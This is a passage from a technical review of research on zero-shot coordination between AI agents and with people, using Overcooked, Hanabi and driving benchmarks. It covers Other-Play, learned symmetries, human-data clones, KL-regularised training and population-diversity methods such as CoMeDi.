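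Higher levels bring back some inference. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner usually takes sensible actions, so if the partner passes up an apparently good move, the agent suspects a reason that it can't see. This helps with the clone up to a point. In three-player games, the best score with the clone, 14.09, came from level 2. The clone is a weak player, averaging 17.46 in three-player games with copies of itself, so poor coordination explains at most part of the gap between 14.09 and 25.

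Off-belief learning has trouble when players act at the same moment, as in Overcooked. The designer can work around this by having one player move first and hiding the move from the other, but the choice of who goes first may change the result. The lever game shows another weakness. If the second player assumes the first pulled a lever at random, each lever that pays 1 is worth 0.1 and the odd one only 0.09. The second player therefore guesses among the nine better levers, which is the mistake Other-Play was designed to prevent. Hu and colleagues also note that people adapt to each other and introduce conventions during a game, which their method does not do.

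### When several solutions are equally good

The argument that every designer should use Other-Play assumes that its best policy is unique. Treutlein and colleagues constructed a game with two levers and two rounds in which that assumption is false. The players earn 1 for each match and lose 1 for each mismatch, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. Both have to guess in the first round. If they match, they can use that lever as a reference point in the second round, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever.

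Two players who both repeat or both switch will match in the first round half the time and then earn 1 in the second. After a mismatch they can only guess again, which earns zero on average. The first round also averages zero, so the expected total is 0.5 for either pair. No other policy does better under Other-Play, so separate runs may produce repeaters or switchers. When a repeater meets a switcher, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the expected total is −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a problem like this, rather than imperfect training, may explain why Other-Play alone left a gap of more than eight points in Hanabi.

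The clash disappears if designers can agree on how to choose among equally good policies. Treutlein and colleagues had each designer train up to 32 policies, score them with a shared, randomly weighted neural network, and keep the one with the highest score. They prove that such tie-breaking is optimal when designers can share a learning algorithm but no labels, and it came close to the best possible cross-play score in two small games. But they consider it unsatisfactory, because a shared random network is the kind of arbitrary agreement that zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. They would prefer to let designers share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the boundary is vague. One such idea might be a bias towards simple behaviour, which would favour repeating a choice that worked. Many people would probably repeat it too, but an Other-Play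 agent may have learned to switch.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lets Other-Play agents read each other's attention during play. The agents use this information to converge on the same choice where ordinary Other-Play agents have no signal to coordinate on.

Another objection to Other-Play is that the designer must know the symmetries in advance. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but Gessler and colleagues found that in Overcooked the symmetries differ from one kitchen to the next. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), agents learn the symmetries instead. A relabelling counts as a symmetry if it turns high-scoring policies into other high-scoring policies, even if it doesn't preserve the rules of the game. With 11 learned symmetries, agents averaged 21.64 in Hanabi cross-play. The same base method scored 8.61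 with all 120 colour symmetries supplied and 4.02 with none.

The method worked less well in a kitchen from OvercookedV2. The cross-play score rose only from 6.74 to 15.8, while the agents' score with their own partners fell from about 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mainly because the agents did worse with their own partners, so a small gap alone doesn't show that the method worked. Learned symmetries don't solve the two-lever game either, because repeaters and switchers are not relabelled versions of each other.

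### How training settings affect conventions

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain self-play can do much better in cross-play than earlier results suggested. Many learning algorithms give agents a small bonus for keeping their actions varied. Forkel and colleagues raised the weight of this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 and, after training, had each agent always take its most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, the cross-play score rose from 15.45 to 24.45, while the score with the agents' own partners barely changed. In four-player games, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

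A large enough bonus for randomness discourages agents from committing to an arbitrary code early in training. Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, every run then ends with the same policy, which favours no label over an equivalent one. That much randomness can also prevent useful behaviour. In one version of the cat-and-dog game, showing Bob the animal loses 8 points but still leaves a net gain of 2 if he then answers correctly. Agents trained with a bonus large enough to prevent private codes ended the game for 1 point instead, because Bob answered too unreliably during training to make up for the lost points. In Yokai, a newer coordination game, the gap closed only when the agents could no longer learn to play well.

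A larger bonus also improved cross-play in Overcooked, but there it's hard to say why. Partners that act more randomly are less able to maintain a convention, and they also take the agent into more situations. Separating these effects requires an experiment that changes the situations but keeps the same partner.

### A failure without any convention

Gessler and colleagues first made the distinction in a toy problem, the Button Game. Alice again sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name it. Alice presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Counting from zero, button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Whichever button Alice presses, an even-numbered bulb means cat and an odd-numbered one means dog, so Bob can get every answer right without any agreement with her.

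Ten pairs trained in self-play still failed when they swapped partners. If Alice always presses button 3, Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7 during training and learns only what those two mean. When another Alice lights bulb 12, which Bob has never seen, he may answer wrongly. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice in the experiment. In cross-play scores, the self-play pairs' failure looks much like a clash of conventions, but experience with the other bulbs is enough to fix it.

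### Adding unfamiliar situations to self-play

To find out which problem arises in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in each of the five original kitchens by ordinary self-play. They trained another ten in the same way but changed where the practice games started. Before each of ten rounds of training, they had these agents play together in every pairing and saved every tenth situation that arose. Each agent then trained with copies of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved situation. Both groups received the same total amount of training.

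This exposes an agent to kitchens as unfamiliar agents left them, but the agent never trains with those other agents, so they can't develop shared conventions by practising together. The saved situations may still reflect some of the other agents' habits, such as which counters they use.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Cross-play | Gap | With added situations: own partner | Cross-play | Gap |
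|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

In Forced Coordination, the added situations removed almost the whole gap. In Counter Circuit, they more than doubled the cross-play score, and no pair failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mostly tests state coverage, meaning how many of the test situations the agent has already seen in training, and is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

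The evidence for this is strong in Forced Coordination and weaker in Coordination Ring, where 60% of the gap remained. Some agents in that kitchen had discovered faster strategies, which widened the gap by raising their scores with their own partners. The rest may come from situations the agents still hadn't seen, or from clashes over conventions such as which way to walk round the ring. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

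The saved situations also came from games among the same ten agents that later took part in the test. A designer preparing an agent to meet strangers would not have situations from those strangers' games. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why the agents fail than about how to prepare them for people.

The rules of the original game help to explain why conventions matter so little. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have the same information and can each work out a good plan afresh at every step. They fail to coordinate only if their plans clash at that moment. The kitchens also contain no random events, and the cooks always start in the same places, so a pair that trains together can in principle succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. That prepares them poorly for a partner who does anything else.

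### Kitchens with hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that experience with more situations would not be enough. The cooks see only the area around them and there are several ingredients. The game draws a recipe at random and displays it on an indicator that a cook can see only from nearby. A correct delivery still earns 20 points, but a wrong one can cost 20. The new kitchens fall into three groups, each with a simple and a more complex layout:

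- In Grounded Coordination, only one cook can see the recipe and the other has to prepare it. The informed cook can pay to press a button that reveals the recipe, or use a free signal such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. Strangers have to use this feedback to build a code as they play, and no fixed policy will do.
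- In Demo Cook, the cooks get neither the button nor the feedback. The uninformed cook has to work out the recipe by watching what the other puts in the pot.

Self-play agents averaged about 145 to 194 points with their own partners in these kitchens. Gessler and colleagues compared the agents' cross-play scores with those of three other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a collection of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

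| Layout | Self-play | Self-play with added situations | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

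The negative scores come from pairs that keep delivering the wrong soup. In recordings of the games, self-play agents use signals such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter to indicate the recipe. With a stranger the signal fails, and the agents either stop moving or keep delivering wrong dishes. An agent can't learn what a stranger means by an onion on the middle counter from more experience of unusual kitchens, just as it can't learn which lever a stranger will pull by practicing with the levers.

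Adding situations did cut the gap in Demo Cook Simple, from 138 to 54. What a cook puts in the pot there means the same thing whichever cook does it, much as an even-numbered bulb does in the Button Game. Brittleness and clashing conventions can therefore both occur in the same kitchen.

Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive average in every layout, but its best cross-play score was 46 and its agents did poorly even with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues note that they used a small collection of partners and that a copy of the agent is an unfamiliar partner for this method. Scores varied widely between pairs, so small differences in the table mean little. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the Grounded Coordination kitchens by pressing the button, but didn't include it in the comparison.

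### How to read earlier Overcooked results

Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent may have succeeded partly because its erratic partner exposed it to more situations. The state-coverage result suggests that wider exposure could also partly explain the success of any method that beats self-play in the original kitchens, with or without human data.

Coordinating with people can still be hard in the original kitchens. The gap between AI agents was close to zero in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, yet Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had trouble with people in both because the agents kept to one path or one pot. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies trained different agents, but a small gap between AI agents could hide both a convention that people don't share and situations that only people create.

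To test cross-play, researchers usually run the same program several times, whereas real designers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters. They created 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai by varying details such as the network and the learning rate schedule, and kept the 11 that learned to play competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. For this method in this game, repeated runs of one program are therefore a reasonable substitute for separately written ones.

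Human partners, however, use conventions that no agent could derive from the rules of a game. An agent that avoids arbitrary conventions of its own may still not know those of the online Hanabi players whose games Dizdarević and colleagues collected. Nobody has yet established how much of the trouble with people in the original Overcooked kitchens comes from such conventions, or whether the added situations would help as much with human partners as they did with other agents.

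## Does training against a model learned from human data fix it?

Recordings of people's games contain the conventions that an agent can't derive from the rules. Carroll and colleagues trained their human-aware agent with a clone learned from such recordings, but it still had trouble with unusual behaviour. Gessler and colleagues report that it was among the agents that stalled when a person left plates on several counters.

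### Placing a cloned person in the training environment

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single learner in an environment that responds to its actions. A second player complicates this, because what happens next depends on both of them. Carroll and colleagues freeze the clone and treat its choices as part of the environment, like the cooking time of a soup. Training then works as follows:

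1. The program gives a description of the kitchen to the agent and to the clone.
2. The clone outputs a probability for each action, and the program draws one action at random.
3. The agent chooses its own action without seeing the clone's.
4. The game carries out both actions and gives the agent the shared reward.
5. After many games, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The clone stays the same.

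If the agent takes action a in situation s, the probability of ending up in situation s′ is

sum over the clone's actions b of clone(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b),

where T stands for the rules of the game. To the agent, a partner who steps aside 70% of the time is no different from a door that is open 70% of the time. The agent therefore learns a best response to the clone, or something close to it. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, explain what goes wrong when the clone is an imperfect model of people.

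### How a clone differs from a person

Clones of human Overcooked players learn from very few games. Carroll and colleagues' 2019 recordings are still the usual source, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 9 to 14 games per kitchen for training a clone and 3 to 5 for the proxy used to test the result.

A clone's errors also build on one another. The recordings contain only situations that people reached, so each mistake can take the clone somewhere less familiar, where it is more likely to make another. Even if the chance of a mistake stayed at 1% per timestep, the clone would complete fewer than 2% of 400-step games without one.

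Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone that matched recorded drivers' actions 97–99% of the time. When it drove every car in the same traffic scenes, only about half of the cars reached their destinations, and 14% collided. This drop was partly because the clone had learned only from the cars that carried the recording equipment. Dizdarević and colleagues found a similar problem in the card game Hanabi, where three-player teams of clones lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in about 71% of games.

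Reinforcement learning can make these errors worse by exploiting them. If an odd move makes the clone play slightly better, the agent learns to use it, even though it would confuse a person. Hu and colleagues' clone averaged 19.72 points in Hanabi with a copy of itself, while an agent trained with the clone reached 23.19 when playing with it. With 56 people, the agent averaged 16.73. Many of those people were beginners, so exploitation may not explain the whole drop, but the agent's score with the clone was a poor guide to its score with people.

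Cloning also averages over people's different habits. Suppose that half of the recorded cooks in Coordination Ring always walk clockwise and the other half anticlockwise. A clone that sees only the current state of the kitchen learns to choose each direction half the time. Over five separate choices, it keeps to one direction only one time in 16, so an agent that trains with it prepares for a partner who keeps turning round, unlike any of the recorded cooks.

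Clones also blend skill levels, so they don't represent the range from beginner to expert. Hu and colleagues note that clones often play worse than the average person in their training data, which makes it hard for an agent to learn how to work with a strong player. But their own clone scored above the human average of 15.88, partly because it always took its most probable action and so left out people's occasional blunders.

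Finally, a clone does not learn from experience with the agent as people do. In a later Overcooked study, about half of the participants described themselves as new to the game, and scores rose as they played more rounds. Training with a fixed clone doesn't reward an agent for relying on this improvement or encouraging it. Dizdarević and colleagues' clones have a memory of the current game, so they can respond to an unexpected move, but their networks don't change. Carroll and colleagues suggested repeatedly recording people playing with the agent's latest version and retraining the clone on those games. That would correct some errors but require a new round of human testing each time.

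### Generating a range of partners

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single clone with a model that can produce many different partners. Its method, GAMMA, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses a recording into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the recorded behaviour from that code.

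In GAMMA, the encoder turns one player's part of a game into a code of 16 numbers. The decoder predicts the player's next action from this code and the player's history up to that point. Information such as the player's skill or preferred route makes the prediction easier, so the encoder tends to learn to include it in the code. In Coordination Ring, for example, changing the code could change whether the simulated cook keeps going clockwise or anticlockwise.

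Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

prediction error + β × distance between the encoder's codes and a standard bell curve.

The model is called "variational" because its encoder outputs a bell curve of likely codes for each recording instead of a single code. The second quantity keeps these curves near a common centre, so that a random code usually produces a plausible player, often one who mixes features of several recorded players. Otherwise, the codes could form separate clusters, and a code drawn from between them might produce nonsense. The number β sets the weight of this second quantity relative to accurate prediction.

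To train an agent, the program draws a new code before each game, and the decoder plays as the partner that code represents until the game ends. The agent learns by reinforcement learning to maximise its average reward across partners. The recordings can come from people or from a simulated partner population, which is much cheaper. Liang and colleagues used 100,000 simulated games for each model trained on simulated recordings.

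Many simulated players don't behave like any human, so the researchers use a small amount of human data to steer the sampling. They encode the human games, average the codes, and draw new ones from a bell curve centred on that average. They also continue training the decoder on the human games. For Counter Circuit they had only 15 games from the 2019 dataset, and for a new kitchen they recorded 38 shorter ones. If people fall into two distinct groups, the average code may lie between them and represent a way of playing that few people use.

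Adjusting a model too much to so little data can also make it perform worse. In an early round of tests with people, retraining both networks gave a score of 34 in the new kitchen, compared with 104 for retraining the decoder alone. Liang and colleagues think the fully retrained model had fitted its few human games too closely. A larger β later fixed most of the problem.

### GAMMA's results with people

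Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person played 60-second games with different agents in random order and rated each agent afterwards. The study compared nine agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second has a similar layout but offers both onions and tomatoes, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup.

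Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population-based Training (MEP) and CoMeDi each produced a simulated population, and a pair of agents learned from each one. MEP and CoMeDi explicitly reward differences between partners. In each pair, one agent trained directly with the population and the other trained with partners that GAMMA generated from it.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Multi-strategy: direct | Multi-strategy: GAMMA |
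|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP plus human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

Combining simulated and human data gave the highest average score in both kitchens. In Counter Circuit it scored significantly higher than every direct method, but in Multi-strategy Counter its lead over ordinary training with a clone could easily be chance (p = 0.426). The improvement from adding GAMMA to MEP in Counter Circuit wasn't significant either (p = 0.639). Liang and colleagues report gains of 60% and 43% over the strongest earlier methods, but the gains calculated from the scores in their table are about 20% and 9%.

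Using only human recordings, GAMMA helped in one kitchen but scored lower than the plain clone method in the other. A few dozen games are probably too few for an autoencoder to learn the range of human play. Simulated data also has gaps. The CoMeDi population for Multi-strategy Counter never used tomatoes, so the partners generated from it didn't either, and both agents trained from that population did badly with people.

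Tests with a human proxy would have missed much of the benefit of combining simulated and human data. When playing with a proxy, the agent trained on both ended up with no clear advantage over the clone-trained agent. When playing with people in Counter Circuit, it scored 91.1, while the clone-trained agent scored 53.5. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tests to the clone-trained agent's ability to exploit a proxy much like its own training partner.

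### Reward with a penalty for departing from human play

Human-regularised reinforcement learning uses the clone as a reference for the agent's own behaviour. The agent can train in self-play, but it loses some reward when its choices differ from those the clone would make. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write the goal as maximising the expected total, over a game, of

reward − λ × D(clone, agent).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

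D(clone, agent) = sum over actions a of clone(a) × log[clone(a) / agent(a)].

Suppose the clone turns left or right with equal probability. An agent that turns left 60% of the time has a divergence of 0.02. At 99%, the divergence is 1.61, because the agent almost never turns right, which people often do.

The penalty matters most when several actions earn about the same reward. The swerving robots, for example, do equally well on either side, so even a small penalty can make them choose the side that people use. When people make a serious mistake, copying it can lose more reward than the penalty for acting differently, so the agent learns not to copy it. The method can therefore produce partners that are both competent and human-like. If λ is too large, the agent also copies the mistakes, and if it is too small, the agent may settle on its own conventions.

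Cornelisse and Vinitsky needed only 30 minutes of driving data. With λ at 0.06, their agents stayed about 60% closer to recorded human paths than ordinary self-play agents did, while the share that reached their destinations fell by about 1%. Cars that replayed the recorded actions went off the road more than 12% of the time, partly because the recordings were noisy, while the trained agents did so only 2–4% of the time.

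Earlier versions of the idea come from work on games. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied the penalty while a program searched for its next move. Hu and colleagues then used it at three stages in Hanabi, starting from about 240,000 human games. They first generated new games with penalties of different strengths, which gave them a partner model that could play at levels from average to exceptional. They then trained an agent with this model, again using a penalty, and finally let the agent search ahead during play to avoid disastrous moves.

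The tests with people were encouraging but inconclusive. The 56 participants averaged 17.18 points with the new agent and 16.73 with the agent trained on an ordinary clone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both agents did better than human experts, who averaged 14.54 with the same participants. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.23 with the new one and 21.21 with the other (p = 0.097).

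The penalty has clearer benefits for building test partners. Dizdarević and colleagues used it to reduce the share of zero-score games in three-player Hanabi from about 71% to 0.27%. In the two-player game, the refined models were three to eight percentage points less accurate than the original clones at predicting human moves. *JaxAHT* used the same approach to build a human-like partner for a food-collecting game from 1,299 games by 180 participants.

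### How much human data is enough?

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of human data. They trained driving agents in self-play for 20 billion simulated steps, or more than 60 years of driving, with a penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate human drivers. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for crashing or leaving the road. In the tests, one car followed the trained policy while all other road users repeated recorded human movements.

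| Human driving data | At-fault collisions: self-play with penalty | At-fault collisions: imitation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | – |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 25.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| 52 days | – | 1.6% |

Most of the benefit came from the first half hour. Ten minutes was too little, because total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% even though at-fault collisions fell. The penalty also slowed the cars, raising the average trip from 38 steps to 64, so part of the improvement may come from lower speed rather than human conventions. This is a limited test of coordination because recorded drivers can't brake or wave someone through.

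The same study includes agents trained directly against the recorded road users. They caused fewer collisions with recorded traffic (0.2–0.3%) but did worse when every car followed the trained policy, as one would expect after training against road users that never react.

Half an hour of human data is not enough for every task. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player Hanabi games, or roughly 120,000 moves, compared with about 18,000 timesteps in half an hour of driving data. An agent trained with a model cloned from these games averaged 19.41 points with the study's human proxies. Human-regularised learning from the same games scored 12.76, while off-belief learning, which used no human data, scored 21.04. When the model was cloned from the full collection of more than 100,000 games, the agent trained with it scored 22.59, but this agent had an advantage because the proxies were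 built from the same collection.

The driving and Hanabi agents probably need to learn different things from the human data. In driving, the reward already punishes crashes, and a few recordings can show the agent a normal speed or following distance. Hanabi players also use rare conventions that may hardly appear in a small sample.

### Human recordings or simulated variety?

The main argument for human data is that nothing else shows what people actually do. A designer can simulate thousands of partners without including the convention a person will use. Liang and colleagues' results in Multi-strategy Counter support this argument. Training with a plain clone of human players beat training directly with any of the simulated populations, although earlier reports had found Fictitious Co-Play better than training with cloned humans. But in Counter Circuit, MEP's simulated partners produced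 a much better agent than the clone did.

Simulation is easier to scale, and several newer agents rely on it. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports an Overcooked agent that played successfully with people without training on human data, though it can cope only with partners who resemble those it trained with. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested a related approach with 119 people, and its agent scored significantly higher than GAMMA. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines generated partners with adversarial training.

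Designers can also model human partners without recording people's play. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) generates partners from published measurements of human perception and movement. These partners behave much like real players but vary less, and agents trained with them match the strongest alternatives when tested with other AI agents. A planned study with people will also check whether the rankings from those tests hold for human partners. Reaction times and motor limits may be enough for games that depend on timing, but an agent can't learn from them what a Hanabi player means by a hint.

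## Does training with many different simulated partners fix it?

A designer can easily make hundreds of simulated partners. An agent that learns to work with enough different partners may also be able to work with a person. Whether this works depends on how the partners differ, and researchers have tried several ways of varying them.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues set out to train an agent for people without using human data. They expected human partners to vary in two main ways. One person may pass the agent on the left and another on the right, and some people play much better than others. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, prepares the agent for both in two stages:

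1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random numbers that set up each network. Save a copy of each agent before training, at the point where it earns half its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent by reinforcement learning, drawing its partners at random from the pool.

Separate training runs can settle on different conventions, and the saved copies range from helpless to expert. The earlier copies require no extra training because every agent passes through those stages anyway. In population-based training, partners adapt to one another and tend to end up playing alike, whereas a frozen partner never changes, so the agent has to adjust to it. The agent's network has a memory, so it can take into account what its partner has done so far in the game.

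Strouse and colleagues trained agents with different pools of simulated partners to find out which kind of variety mattered. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game across the five original kitchens.

| Partners in the pool | With the human proxy | With unfamiliar self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three copies of each agent | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
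| Final copies only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Final copies only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three copies, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The pool of final copies still contained 32 separately trained experts, so it could include many conventions, but the agent trained with it delivered less than half as many soups with the human proxy. Weaker partners need a different kind of help, and they also dawdle, get in the way and leave things in odd places. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but the result fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that the original kitchens mostly test state coverage.

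Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people on Prolific. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method, in random order, and after every two games said which partner they preferred and how strongly. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups (p < 0.001 against each alternative), and people preferred it to every other agent. Leaving out the earlier copies lowered the score with people too. People delivered about as many soups with an agent trained on a human clone as with one from a jointly trained population, but they liked the clone-trained agent better (p = 0.003).

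The recordings suggest why the new agent did well. It used the two pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests it and its partner blocked each other less. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

The study is weaker evidence that simulated partners are better than human data, because the clone used in training had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had. Liang and colleagues' later tests with people favoured the clone-trained agent.

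### When separate training runs produce the same partner

Fictitious Co-Play does not force the 32 agents to differ. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) generated a population this way in Overcooked and found that nearly all the partners concentrated on fetching onions, so the agent that trained with them seldom had to fetch any. In tests with four unfamiliar partners, it put no onions in the pots, and it scored zero with its worst partner.

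A similar failure occurs in a kitchen where the cooks can make either onion or tomato soup. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, describe a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had learned to make only onion soup. It worked well with people who did the same, but it spoiled the plans of those who preferred tomatoes. Many researchers have therefore added an explicit reward for difference, so that training looks for the population with the highest value of

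average self-play return + α × diversity,

where α sets how much diversity counts. The methods differ mainly in how they define diversity.

### Different actions and different paths

Maximum Entropy Population-based Training, or MEP, looks at the partners' actions. In each situation, it averages the probabilities that all the partners give to each action and calculates the entropy of the result:

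entropy = −(sum over actions a of average(a) × log average(a)).

During self-play, Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) gives each partner a bonus for the entropy of the partners' average policy, which is high when that policy spreads its probability over many actions. When MEP trains the final agent, it picks the more difficult partners more often.

TrajeDi, short for Trajectory Diversity, compares whole sequences of play. It measures how far each partner's distribution over sequences lies from the population's average distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and takes the mean of these distances. The result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A population of two partners who make a single choice between left and right shows how this differs from MEP's bonus:

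| The two partners | MEP's entropy | TrajeDi's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Both always turn left | 0 | 0 |
| Both choose at random | 0.69 | 0 |
| One always turns left, the other right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

MEP gives two identical random partners the same bonus as two partners with opposite habits, while TrajeDi gives a bonus only if the partners differ.

Both methods can still reward differences that don't matter. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two Overcooked teams that divide the work identically but take different routes. A cook could switch teams without any loss of reward, yet a measure based on actions or paths treats the teams as different.

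The problem appeared in an experiment with a small game in which neither player can see the other's moves. Many compatible policies can reach one outcome, but only one policy can reach a second. Rewarding partners for choosing different actions usually led them all to the first outcome by different sequences of moves. An agent trained with these partners would never encounter the strategy that leads to the second outcome.

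### Penalising success with other partners

Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, uses the reward itself to decide whether two partners differ. It creates partners one at a time. For each new one, it finds the earlier partner with which the new one scores best, and looks for the highest value of

J(new, new) − α × J(new, closest earlier partner).

A new partner gains nothing by taking a different route if it still cooperates well with the earlier partners. In the small game, CoMeDi reliably found a partner for each outcome.

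Sarkar and colleagues justify the penalty by imagining that each real partner gets the most suitable member of the population as a teammate. Adding a new member then raises the expected return by at least

p × [J(new, new) − J(new, closest earlier partner)],

where p is the probability that a real partner plays like the new member. The training objective leaves out p, so a strategy that nobody uses counts as much as one that half of all people use.

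BRDiv (best-response diversity) applies the same idea to pairs of a partner and its best response. It trains each pair to score well together, and each partner to score poorly with other partners' best responses. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) call such objectives adversarial diversity in *ROTATE*.

### Partners that fail on purpose

A partner can also lower its cross-play score by deliberately failing with strangers. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook that starts with a signal they call a handshake, putting a plate in an unusual place. If its teammate picks up the plate, the cook treats its teammate as a copy of itself and works normally. Otherwise, the cook does nothing for the rest of the game.

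A made-up example shows why training can favour this behaviour. A partner with a different strategy earns 200 points with a copy of itself and 60 with the closest earlier partner. With α set to 1, its total is 200 − 60 = 140. A saboteur cooks just like the earlier partner, but loses 5 points on a handshake and then refuses to work with any partner that doesn't return it. It earns 195 with a copy of itself and nothing with the earlier partner, so its total is 195. Training therefore selects the saboteur, although it adds no new way of cooking.

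Saboteurs make poor training partners. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent has little to learn from if the reward is low whatever it does. The agent may also spend its training preparing for behaviour it is unlikely to meet in use.

CoMeDi counters sabotage with extra practice games, called mixed-play. For a random length of time at the start of each game, the program draws the players' moves from a mixture of self-play and cross-play, and the new partner learns nothing from this part. The game then switches, without warning, to ordinary self-play with the normal reward. The partner can no longer take an untouched plate as a sign to stop working, because it may be about to earn reward with a copy of itself. The full objective adds the return from these games, weighted by β.

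Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game where two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move at every step, and they earn reward by landing on the same position. If either walks off the line, the game ends with a large penalty. Without mixed-play, a player walked off in 16% of cross-play games. With β at 0.5, nobody did, and the new partner got a perfect score with a copy of itself. With β at 1, the new partner played exactly like the earlier one in 24% of games, so too much mixed-play brings back the lack of variety that the method is meant to prevent.

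Another method prevents sabotage in Hanabi by reinterpreting past moves, much as off-belief learning does. The method relies on hidden information, which the original Overcooked kitchens don't have.

### CoMeDi with 25 people

Sarkar and colleagues trained an agent to follow the conventions that CoMeDi had found and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for an agent trained the same way without mixed-play. An agent whose partners were rewarded for choosing different actions scored 2.24, and a self-play agent scored 2.08. The CoMeDi agent beat all three (p < 0.001) and got the best ratings. It also scored higher than the average of 3.25 for games with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

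Mixed-play discourages sabotage, but it also makes partners continue from situations that ordinary self-play would never reach. Gessler and colleagues also improved cross-play in this kitchen by adding situations. Some of CoMeDi's advantage could therefore come from covering more situations rather than from reducing sabotage.

### Searching for the agent's weak points

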